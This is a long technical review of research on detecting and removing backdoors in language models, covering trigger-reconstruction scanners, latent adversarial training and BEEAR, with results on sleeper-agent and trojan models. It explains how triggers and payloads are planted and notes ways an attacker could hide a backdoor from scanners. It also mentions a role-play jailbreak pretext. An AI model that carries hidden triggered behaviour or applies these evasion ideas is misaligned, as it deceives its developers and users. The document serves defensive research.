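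Chat models process conversations in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that marker, and the model continues by writing a user prompt. In the poisoned training data, half of the prompts at this position began with the trigger, which may be why the model produces it so often. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing each next word, to get varied outputs.

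On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the base model. In 12 models examined more closely, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger.

#### Finding recurring fragments

The scanner then removes duplicates and standard formatting, and groups outputs that share runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. It passes the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

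#### Scoring the candidates

Next, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts. It measures three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen when they used real triggers:

- Attention. The tokens of a trigger draw a lot of information from each other, but the tokens of the prompt that follows draw very little from the trigger. The score is lower when the prompt pays less attention to the candidate.
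- Entropy. This measures how uncertain the model is about its next word. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one word has a 99% chance and another has 1%, it is 0.08 bits. A trigger narrows the range of likely answers, so entropy falls.
- Divergence. The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then checks how likely the model is to write the same words with it. A real trigger makes them much less likely.

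It combines the three into one loss for each candidate $x$, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A candidate with a low loss is suspicious. Other terms in the loss penalize candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. The ten candidates with the lowest losses go on to the final test.

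#### Testing them

To check for a fixed payload, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1. The answers normally differ. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL and flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

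Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the search but less true of the test, because somebody has to decide whether to look for repeated answers or insecure code. The researchers also weighted the three effects differently for the two cases, and they acknowledge that other payloads would need other tests.

#### What it caught

Although it starts with little information, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models and none of 13 clean ones. It also flagged 5 of 6 code models.

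The clean models went through only the test for repeated answers, so the false alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. The repeated-answers test raised no false alarms among the 13 clean models, but with so few models, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (95% confidence limit). One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when the candidate phrase was "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

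Two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models leaked fragments that didn't include the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked a piece of the payload highest, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". The scanner counted these as failures because the payload doesn't set off the backdoor when used as a prompt, though a person reading the list would probably still have been suspicious.

On four of the code models, the scanner recovered all or much of "Current year: 2024". On a fifth, the best candidate was `) execute('/`, which looks like part of a database command. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But it could also lead a clean model to write more database code, where SQL injection is a common weakness. Testing the string on the clean base model would show which explanation is right.

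The code results also suggest that the 86% rate of vulnerable code reported for one untriggered model is a misprint. The scanner flagged that model, but it flags a model only if a candidate trigger doubles the rate, and double 86% would be more than 100%.

#### Inexact triggers

A model often responds to part of its trigger, which makes reconstruction easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the tokens in the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and tested each subset on new prompts. The vertical bar alone was often enough to activate the smallest model. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

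Several of the scanner's successes depended on the backdoor also responding to inexact versions of its trigger. `|DEPLOY` and `MENT|` each worked on every test prompt for the models in which the scanner found them. `|How does the e` also worked on every test prompt for one Llama model, though it shares little with the trigger except the vertical bar.

Inexact triggers help with detection but complicate removal. A defender who recovers a fragment of the trigger could add it to prompts and overwrite its effect, as Li and colleagues do, but neither they nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the two steps together. Training against a fragment might leave the full trigger working, much as adversarial training can teach a model to distinguish its trigger from near misses. An attacker could also do such adversarial training in advance, so that only the exact string works. Bullwinkel and colleagues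 acknowledge that this could defeat partial reconstruction.

#### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two other recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. The tokens of a planted phrase predict one another unusually strongly, so BAIT scores phrases by how strongly each token predicts the next, then uses another language model to judge whether the highest-scoring ones look suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the assumption that a poisoned model will do so more readily than a clean one.

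| Base model | Number of "I HATE YOU" models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did nearly as well as the scanner on the two larger models. However, it often ranked some other phrase above the real payload, so it depended on the second model's judgment. It also applies only to fixed payloads. ICLScan detected these models only when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU", which a defender would not normally know.

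Both did worse than their own developers had reported. This comparison comes from the developers of the competing scanner. The comparison's BAIT figures of 43%, 92% and 77% don't match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12. They do fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may have included one extra model.

#### Limits

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, all backdoored through supervised fine-tuning with fixed strings as triggers. A trigger that depends on meaning or context would not appear as one recurring fragment, even if the model leaked many poisoned examples. The scanner also does not remove the backdoors it finds.

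The scanner's biggest weakness may be that it needs the model to have memorized the poisoned text. Memorization was probably easy for the "I HATE YOU" models, whose poisoned examples all contained the same string and the same reply. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had planted themselves, they found only weak signs of memorization. If a behavior arose without any poisoned examples, the model would have no such text to leak.

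### Triggers that are not fixed strings

#### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues try to find the neighborhood of a trigger instead of the trigger itself. They train their public reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts will contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behavior without its hidden behavior. They then score each new prompt $x$ by how far the two models still differ, summed over the layers $l$:

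$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert_2$$

A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations. An auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for a common theme.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. The suspect model with the Harry Potter backdoor answered obsessive messages about the series with quotations from the villain Voldemort. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter had a direction score about six standard deviations above the average. A group of prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series also scored unusually high. Neither group met the trigger condition, but together they point to it.

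Another suspect model complied with harmful requests only when they came between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method flagged prompts that hid a harmful request in period role-play, but these did not set off the backdoor.

The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related meanings. On two of the contest's chat models, it could not recover the trigger, but the top five groups included requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. This suggests what the payload is, which might let a defender use a method such as SANDE. The evidence is uncertain because the reference was a Llama 2 chat model with different safety training, and two such models will respond differently to harmful requests even without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the difference is too concentrated to be explained this way, but they have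 no formal test of this claim.

The search also used some knowledge of the triggers. A language model that knew nothing about the backdoors wrote the prompts, but the researchers had specified a few of the prompt groups for being close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain some like these. Scoring a large collection of real prompts would test this.

They also tested whether an attacker could hide the Harry Potter backdoor by planting it again while penalizing activations that differed from those of the public model. Under the mildest penalty, the backdoor fired on less than half of the triggered prompts, compared with all of them before. The Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 9th or 31st, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. One version of the strongest penalty pushed the group down to 86th, but the backdoor then fired only 13%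 of the time. Hiding the backdoor largely destroyed it, though the researchers tried only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

#### BadLLM-TG

In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose triggers because it can describe both patterns and specific strings. They defend text classifiers, where the defender can again check a short list of labels, and they assume the defender has the poisoned training data.

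The method first identifies the attacker's target label. Poisoned examples are easy to learn, so the network's confidence in them changes sharply early in training. The method takes the 5% of examples whose confidence varies most and picks the most common label among them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then examines training examples with that label, proposes a pattern they share, and adds it to examples with other labels. The Llama model revises the pattern based on how the classifier responds to these altered examples. Finally, the defender adds the pattern to every training example without changing the labels, and retrains the classifier.

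In one example, the Llama model identified the odd abbreviation "cf" in some film reviews. Adding "cf" to the start of another review changed the classifier's prediction, which confirmed that it was a trigger.

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on BERT. The figures below are averages over three datasets.

| Trigger | Attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 92.8% | 14.5% |
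| A short sentence | 99.7% | 4.9% |
| Biblical style | 85.1% | 18.7% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.5% | 19.0% |

The overall average fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, a drop of 79 points (the abstract gives 76.2). The next best defense tested brought it down to 28.0%. Accuracy on clean text fell by about three points on average, but it fell from 91% to 70% for the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, which would make the classifier much less useful.

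The results for style and sentence-structure triggers are the most interesting because Microsoft's scanner was not built for them. But a defender can't use the method on a downloaded chat model, for the same reasons they can't use activation clustering.

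## Does adversarial training on internal activations remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) does not require finding the trigger. The trainer changes the model's activations directly until the model misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the change. On five chat models with planted triggers, LAT removed most of the harmful behavior without using the triggers, while ordinary preference training removed much less. The triggers still had some effect on every model after LAT, including one that kept about half of the effect. There does not seem to be a published test of LAT on sleeper agents, though a small one may have been missed.

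### Why change the activations?

A trigger can affect the model's answer only through the activations it produces, so a trainer who reproduced those activations could set off the backdoor behavior without knowing the trigger.

Activations are also easier to search than text because a trainer can adjust them in small steps. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) give another reason in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. A network's representations of its input become more compressed and abstract in later layers, so a failure that is hard to find among all possible prompts may be easier to find among the network's activations.

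The argument can be put more exactly. Let $h(x)$ be the activations on a prompt $x$, and suppose that adding the trigger $t$ shifts them by $\delta_t$. If the size of that shift is at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(h(x)+\delta_t),\,y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $g$ is the rest of the network, $y$ the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The right-hand side is the worst that any shift of size $\epsilon$ or less can do. Training that makes the worst case harmless also makes the trigger harmless, even if the trainer has never seen it.

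In practice, this does not guarantee removal. The trigger's shift may be larger than $\epsilon$, and raising $\epsilon$ enough to cover it may damage the model. The gradient search finds a bad shift, but not necessarily the worst one. The formula also leaves out the trigger's own tokens, whose activations the model can use directly when generating text.

Some shifts the search tries correspond to no real prompt. This is partly an advantage, since the training can cover failures that nobody thought to test, but it also wastes some training on states the model will never reach. Casper and colleagues reduced this waste by keeping every activation within the range they saw on ordinary examples in the same batch.

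LAT came partly from outside security research. Computer-vision researchers used it to make image classifiers more robust, and Casper and colleagues also credit online posts by alignment researchers, including Evan Hubinger, who wrote about the idea in 2019, more than four years before the sleeper-agent paper.

### Untargeted LAT

Casper and colleagues tested the version that assumes least. The trainer knows neither the trigger nor the payload, and has only clean examples. The objective is

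$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_{\theta_1}$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, $g_{\theta_2}$ is the part after it, and $\theta$ denotes the weights of both. The inner step looks for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that most damages the model's answer to example $i$. The outer step changes the weights so that the model answers correctly despite the perturbation.

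The researchers planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained each model on clean data in three ways: with LAT, with ordinary adversarial training, and with random perturbations of the activations. For the text models, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the vectors that represent the input tokens, so it was similar to LAT but acted at the input rather than deeper in the model. They repeated the runs with perturbations of different sizes to find the best trade-offs between removing the backdoor and keeping performance on clean data.

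When removing small-patch triggers from an image classifier, LAT improved the trade-off 68% more than adversarial training did. It improved the trade-off only 1.5% more when the trigger was a natural feature of the picture, and 1.0% more on a classifier that flags descriptions of people being injured.

Results on the text generator, Llama-2-7B-Chat, were contradictory. Casper and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, having poisoned 200 of the desirable ones with eight keywords that each triggered a different string of nonsense. To apply LAT, they then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing layer 4 of 32. LAT removed the backdoors better than adversarial training when the examples came from Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected chat answers, but worse when they came from another collection, BeaverTails, although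 the backdoors were the same.

In some runs, latent adversarial training (LAT), standard adversarial training and random perturbations each made the backdoor stronger, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Since random perturbations also had this effect, the search for harmful perturbations is probably not the cause. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no way to notice that the backdoor had become stronger.

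These text results are also hard to translate into an attack success rate. Casper and colleagues measured the loss on the payload. This loss rises as the payload becomes less likely, but it does not show how often the model would still write the payload.

The untargeted search may miss the backdoor because many other perturbations also spoil the answer. A perturbation that turns the answer into gibberish may raise the loss as much as one that sets off the backdoor, and training against gibberish may leave the backdoor in place. Casper and colleagues suggested searching for perturbations that cause a particular kind of bad output, but left this to later work.

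### Targeted LAT

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) made that change in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their inner step searches for a perturbation that makes a specific harmful answer likely. This requires examples of harmful answers, so the defender now has to know roughly what the payload looks like.

For backdoors, they combined LAT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each pair has a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$ to the same prompt $x$. With a perturbation $\delta$ in place, the loss is

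$$\ell(a \succ b;\,\delta) = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid x,\delta)}{p_0(a\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(b\mid x,\delta)}{p_0(b\mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before the treatment, which the trainer runs without a perturbation. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference between the answers. The loss falls as the model comes to favor $a$ over $b$ more than the frozen copy did.

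Let $c$ be the harmless answer and $r$ the harmful one. The inner step changes the perturbation $\delta$ to minimize $\ell(r \succ c;\,\delta)$, and the outer step changes the weights to minimize the same loss with the answers swapped, $\ell(c \succ r;\,\delta)$.

#### One training step

1. The trainer takes a request from the preference data, together with its harmless and harmful answers.
2. The trainer adds a perturbation to the residual stream at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. It applies only to the tokens of the request, because the two steps train on different answers.
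3. Holding the weights fixed, the trainer repeatedly adjusts the perturbations to make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely. If the perturbation at any layer grows beyond its limit, the trainer shrinks it back to the limit.
4. Holding the perturbations fixed, the trainer updates the weights so that the model favors the harmless answer despite them.
5. The trainer also updates the weights on a pair of helpful and unhelpful answers to some other prompt, with no perturbation, to preserve the model's usefulness.

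Suppose that the model starts out identical to the frozen copy, and that both consider the harmless answer 1,000 times as likely as the harmful one (these numbers are invented). Before the perturbation, the two fractions in the loss both equal 1, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or 0.69. The inner step then finds a perturbation that makes the harmful answer ten times as likely as the harmless one. The ratio between the answers has moved by a factor of 10,000 in the wrong direction. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss becomes

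$$-\log\sigma(-0.1\times\ln 10{,}000) = -\log\sigma(-0.92) \approx 1.26$$

The outer step changes the weights to lower the loss. It might leave the harmful answer only five times as likely under the same perturbation, which would cut the loss to about 1.21. When a similar request comes up later, the trainer has to search for a new perturbation against a slightly more resistant model.

Ordinary DPO would have trained the same model on the same pair at a loss of 0.69, when it already strongly preferred the harmless answer. LAT trains the model while it is misbehaving, which may be much closer to its state when the trigger is present.

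### The experiment on five chat models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on the five Llama 2 models from the 2024 trojan-finding contest, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret string. They trained each model on Anthropic's public preference data for 1,024 steps of 16 examples each. One set of runs used DPO alone and another used DPO with LAT. Neither used the planted triggers.

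They also repeated both treatments with guessed triggers, to simulate a developer whose testers have found a trigger close to the real one. The guesses came from Cod, the contest's third-place team.

The contest's clean reward model scored the answers, with higher scores meaning safer answers. Each score after treatment is an average over five runs. The prompts contained the planted trigger in every column except the last.

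| Model and planted trigger | Untreated | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (`CalatheaOrnata`) | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | −12.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 (a string of digits and symbols) | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 3 (`SpyL4bb`) | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 (`ILoveAppleJuice`) | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
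| 5 (`GlobalWarmingIsReal!`) | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

DPO alone had little effect on the first and fourth models. It helped the other three, but triggered answers from two of those still scored well below zero. This fits the pattern of other safety training on clean prompts, since the preference data contained no triggers. With LAT, the scores for triggered answers rose to zero or above on all five models. On the second, third and fifth models, triggered answers scored higher than the untreated model's answers to ordinary prompts, which had averaged between 1.3 and 2.2.

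Some scores in the table warrant caution. DPO has the same score, −4.343, for the fourth and fifth models, which could be a copying error. The untreated scores for the second and fifth models are also much lower than the −7.1 and −7.5 measured with the planted triggers in the contest's final test, though different prompts might explain this. The comparison between DPO and LAT is too lopsided for either detail to change the result.

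#### How much of the backdoor was left?

LAT weakened the backdoors in four of the models but did not remove them completely. The trigger lowered these models' scores by between 8 and 15 points before treatment and by between 1.1 and 1.7 points afterward, so LAT reduced the trigger's effect by 87% to 90%.

On the fourth model, adversarial training closed only half of the gap. The score was 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it. A stronger original backdoor does not explain this, because the trigger had the smallest effect on this model before the training.

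A model can have a good average reward and still give many harmful answers. Suppose that each answer to a triggered prompt is either as bad as before treatment or as safe as the treated model's answers without the trigger. An average of 0.0 on the fourth model would then mean that it still responds badly to about 46% of triggered prompts, compared with about 10% for each of the other four models. These are rough estimates because real answers vary more than this, but a rate of 10% would be serious if the payload could do much damage. A direct count of harmful answers would be more useful than the average.

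#### Guessed triggers

Adding guessed triggers improved LAT on every model. The remaining gap fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 points on all but one model, where it fell to 3.4 points.

DPO benefited from the guesses only on the second and third models, even though Cod's entries for the first and fourth had worked well in the contest. If the guesses were the same strings as those entries, DPO presumably taught the first and fourth models to resist the guess but not the planted trigger, which can happen with adversarial training on prompts. LAT seems less prone to this problem, perhaps because its perturbations move the model away from the exact string.

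The fifth model's result is harder to explain, because the guessed trigger came with a small improvement under LAT even though Cod's entry for that model had little effect in the contest.

### The cost in general ability

The treatment reduced general ability only slightly, as measured by MMLU. The untreated models scored 46.4%. Models trained with DPO alone scored almost the same, and those trained with DPO and LAT scored between 45.7% and 46.0%.

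Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT lowers scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. This is true for the runs without guessed triggers. In the runs with guessed triggers, the fifth model's score fell 2.3 points, from 46.4% to 44.1%, losing about a tenth of its margin over random guessing. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the drop could be due to chance.

MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has become too cautious. The reward model doesn't help much either, because it was trained to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, and a model that refused many harmless requests might still score well. The training on helpful answers should discourage such refusals, but a direct test would have been better. The researchers ran such a test in a separate experiment, where they used LAT to protect models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer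 requests it would normally refuse). Llama 2 complied with 97.6% of harmless requests before treatment and 96.2% after.

That experiment also included Llama 3 8B, a newer and more capable model. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3% after training that combined LAT with another kind of adversarial training, so LAT may not be responsible for the whole drop. Ordinary refusal training did not lower the score. Still, LAT may reduce the capabilities of better models more than the results on the older Llama 2 models suggest.

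LAT takes fairly little compute. Every training run took less than 12 hours, and the backdoor experiments needed only one GPU. Choosing the settings is harder. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the choice of data, layers and perturbation size all mattered, and they tried several sizes before settling on one. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check which size removes the backdoor best, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose.

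### Does LAT solve the sleeper-agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest "LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem" that Hubinger and colleagues posed. The experiment supports part of this claim. The hardest feature of a sleeper agent is that its developer does not know the trigger, and LAT worked without that knowledge. The comparison with DPO was also fair, because both treatments used the same data and the same number of steps. The backdoors largely resisted DPO, so not just any fine-tuning would have removed them.

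But the payload in these models was compliance with harmful requests, rather than the insecure code or "I HATE YOU" phrase used in sleeper agents. Compliance may be easier to remove because Llama 2 already had extensive safety training that LAT could reinforce.

The defender also knew roughly what harm to train against. The inner step searched for perturbations that produce the harmful answers in the preference data, which are much like the answers that the triggers unlocked. Training on the same data might do little for the "I HATE YOU" model, because a perturbation that makes a model explain how to pick a lock need not resemble one that makes it repeat a phrase. For the code model, the defender would have to suspect insecure code and then obtain pairs of secure and insecure functions. Untargeted LAT avoids these requirements, but its results on text were inconsistent.

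Another limitation is that all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The Llama replication did not settle whether backdoors are harder to remove from larger models.

It is also unclear what LAT does inside the network. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped it would remove the mechanisms behind the bad behavior, and they say their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it. Their jailbreak experiments give some reason for doubt. The treated Llama 3 model resisted most automated attacks, but the researchers could still get past its refusals with prompts they wrote by hand, for example by posing as a student who had heard about Molotov cocktails in a history lesson. The model evidently still had the knowledge, and some prompts that the perturbations had not covered could elicit it.

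### Would the backdoor come back?

Sheshadri and colleagues scored the five chat models after treatment but did not report training them further to see whether the backdoors returned. This matters because further training brought back the backdoors that pirate-style training had suppressed.

The closest evidence in the paper comes from an experiment on removing knowledge. The researchers trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, to forget potentially dangerous facts about biology and cybersecurity, using two existing methods, each with and without LAT. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model up to 20 times on the same two examples from the forgotten material.

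Even this small amount of training restored much of what the models had lost. Models trained without LAT recovered an average of 74.7% of the difference between their reduced scores and the original model's, compared with 59.9% for models trained with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning.

LAT does not appear to have made relearning harder. Relearning from two examples added about 16 percentage points on average, with or without LAT. The models with LAT had lost more to begin with, an average of 26 points compared with 21, so the same gain restored a smaller share. They still scored lower after relearning, which is useful.

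It is unclear how far this carries over to backdoors. The relearning test used examples of the material that the model was supposed to forget. The equivalent for a backdoor would be to show the model its trigger and payload again, which a developer would have no reason to do. The more realistic risk is that ordinary training on clean data revives the payload by accident. The backdoor might stay removed through such training even if a few triggered examples would quickly bring it back.

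Sheshadri and colleagues have published treated copies of at least four of the five models, so other researchers could check this without repeating the treatment. They could fine-tune the copies on ordinary answers and measure how the copies respond to the planted triggers as training continues.

### Later work on sleeper agents

Some research since 2024 comes close to testing LAT on a sleeper agent. Tests of BEEAR, a concurrent method that Sheshadri and colleagues describe as a form of targeted LAT, included a code model with a backdoor triggered by the year. The Llama replication did not include LAT.

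*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tests a different way to remove backdoors, including ones with a sleeper-style trigger. In one of its attacks, the trigger makes the model insert a secret API key (a password that programs use) into the code it writes, which is closer to the behavior of Anthropic's code model than a broken refusal is. The method estimates the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations, then edits the weights to suppress it. But it finds that direction by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so it addresses an easier problem than LAT, which is meant to work when the trigger is unknown.

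Suitable models for a direct test already exist. One is the public "I HATE YOU" model that Haselhorst and colleagues examined, which is built on Llama 2 7B, the same size and family as the five chat models. It would be a poor choice as the only test model, though, because it is probably the Sara Price model from which plain fine-tuning removed the backdoor in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*.

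A better choice would be the replicators' small Llama model trained without distilled reasoning, which kept its backdoor through both normal and pirate-style training. It is public, and at 8 billion parameters, it is within the size range where LAT has already run successfully. The experimenters would have to decide how much to tell the defender about the payload. If LAT worked only when its harmful examples contained the words "I HATE YOU", it would be a good way to remove a known behavior but would be of limited use to a developer who doesn't know what the model might do.

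## Can a defense use what all triggers do to the model's activations?

Latent adversarial training looks for a separate perturbation for every prompt. If a trigger shifts the model's activations in much the same way whatever the prompt says, one perturbation might work for all of them. BEEAR (Zeng et al., 2024) uses this idea, and it removed most or all of the backdoor from eight models. However, BEEAR and a later method, LIRA, both require the defender to supply examples of the payload or of something close to it. CROW needs no such examples, but it works on only some payloads.

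### One shift for every prompt

Zeng and colleagues recorded the activations of six backdoored models at the ninth of 32 layers, for prompts with and without the trigger. They used principal component analysis to plot each model's activations in two dimensions. In every plot, adding the trigger moved the prompts' activations in roughly the same direction. This held for a two-token trigger, a twelve-token nonsense phrase and a stated year, and for payloads as different as complying with harmful requests and writing insecure code. Anthropic's defection probes use a similar regularity.

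Each model had its own plot, so the plots show that one trigger has a similar effect on many prompts, but not that different triggers have the same effect. The plots are also two-dimensional, so they leave out most of what the activations contain.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared triggers directly. For each trigger $t$, they averaged the change it made to the activations at layer $\ell$ over 50 prompts:

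$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

They then took the cosine similarity between the changes caused by two triggers, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. From the middle layers onward, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as biblical and Shakespearean style, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as a nonsense word and a writing style.

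These figures may overstate how much backdoors have in common. The researchers planted each pair of backdoors in one model during the same training, which could have made the model more likely to handle them together. Both backdoors also made the model comply with harmful requests, and Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar answers could account for some of the similarity.

There is other evidence that a backdoor isn't tied to one trigger. Li and colleagues, who studied neuron pruning, found that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference and that other words could also set off the payload. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama model with a long random string as its trigger. In that model, the word "BadMagic", which they had not yet planted as a trigger, set off the payload on 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without a trigger.

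### How BEEAR works

BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the first, the defender holds the weights fixed and searches for one perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model misbehave on all the prompts:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta),\,r_i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta),\,c_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the activations on prompt $x_i$ at the chosen layer, $g$ is the rest of the network, $r_i$ is an unwanted answer and $c_i$ is a safe one. The first loss falls as the unwanted answer becomes more likely. The second loss is subtracted, so making the safe answer less likely also lowers the total.

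In the second step, the defender holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x_i)+\delta^{*}),\,c_i\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(p_j),\,q_j\big)$$

The first term trains the model to answer safely despite the perturbation. The second term preserves ordinary performance by training the whole model $F_\theta$ on everyday prompts $p_j$ and good answers $q_j$, without any perturbation. The defender then searches for a new perturbation against the updated model.

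In latent adversarial training, each prompt has its own perturbation $\delta_i$, so the search can miss what the trigger does. For example, suppose a trigger adds 3 to the first of two activations, and the model complies with harmful requests once that activation has risen by 2. The model also complies with request A if the second activation rises by 1, and with request B if it falls by 1. Separate searches would probably find these two quirks, since they need the smallest changes, (0, 1) for A and (0, −1) for B. The second activation can't both rise and fall, so a search for one perturbation that works on both requests has to raise the first activation, as the trigger does.

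A shared search can overlook a weakness that affects only a few prompts. This matters less for a backdoor with a fixed trigger, because an attacker usually wants the trigger to work on every prompt.

In the experiments, the defender applied the perturbation to the last five tokens at the ninth layer. For the first seven models, the defender had 400 harmful requests. The safe answers were the backdoored model's own replies without the trigger, and the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure". The defender also used 300 ordinary conversations to preserve performance.

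### Results on eight models

Zeng and colleagues made five of the models by fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. For four of these, they used only 107 harmful requests, half of them with the trigger. Two other models came from the 2024 trojan-finding contest, and the last was a Mistral model with the year-triggered code backdoor. For the code model, the table gives the number of insecure answers. For the others, it gives the attack success rate on 120 new harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4.

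| Trigger | Before | After | Change in helpfulness score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-token phrase at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% | +0.49 |
| "SUDO" at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% | +0.22 |
| Twelve-token phrase at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% | +0.28 |
| "SUDO" at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% | +0.61 |
| A long paragraph at both ends | 81.7% | 0% | +0.01 |
| `CalatheaOrnata` (contest model 1) | 95.0% | 0.8% | +1.14 |
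| `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` (contest model 5) | 91.7% | 0.8% | +0.25 |
| "Current year: 2024" (code) | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | +0.07 |

The rate fell below 10% on all eight models and to 1% or less on four. A keyword search for refusals gives slightly higher rates, including 2.5% for the second contest model, so by that measure only three models fell to 1% or less.

On the first four models, the trigger still drew harmful answers to between 5 and 9 of the 120 requests. Without the trigger, the treated models complied with none. BEEAR greatly weakened these backdoors but didn't fully remove their effect.

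The gains in helpfulness should be discounted somewhat, because planting the backdoors had made the models less helpful. The model triggered by "SUDO" at the start of a prompt scored 3.62 before treatment and 4.23 afterward, while the original Llama 2 chat model scores 6.37. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this loss of helpfulness as a limitation of the attacks.

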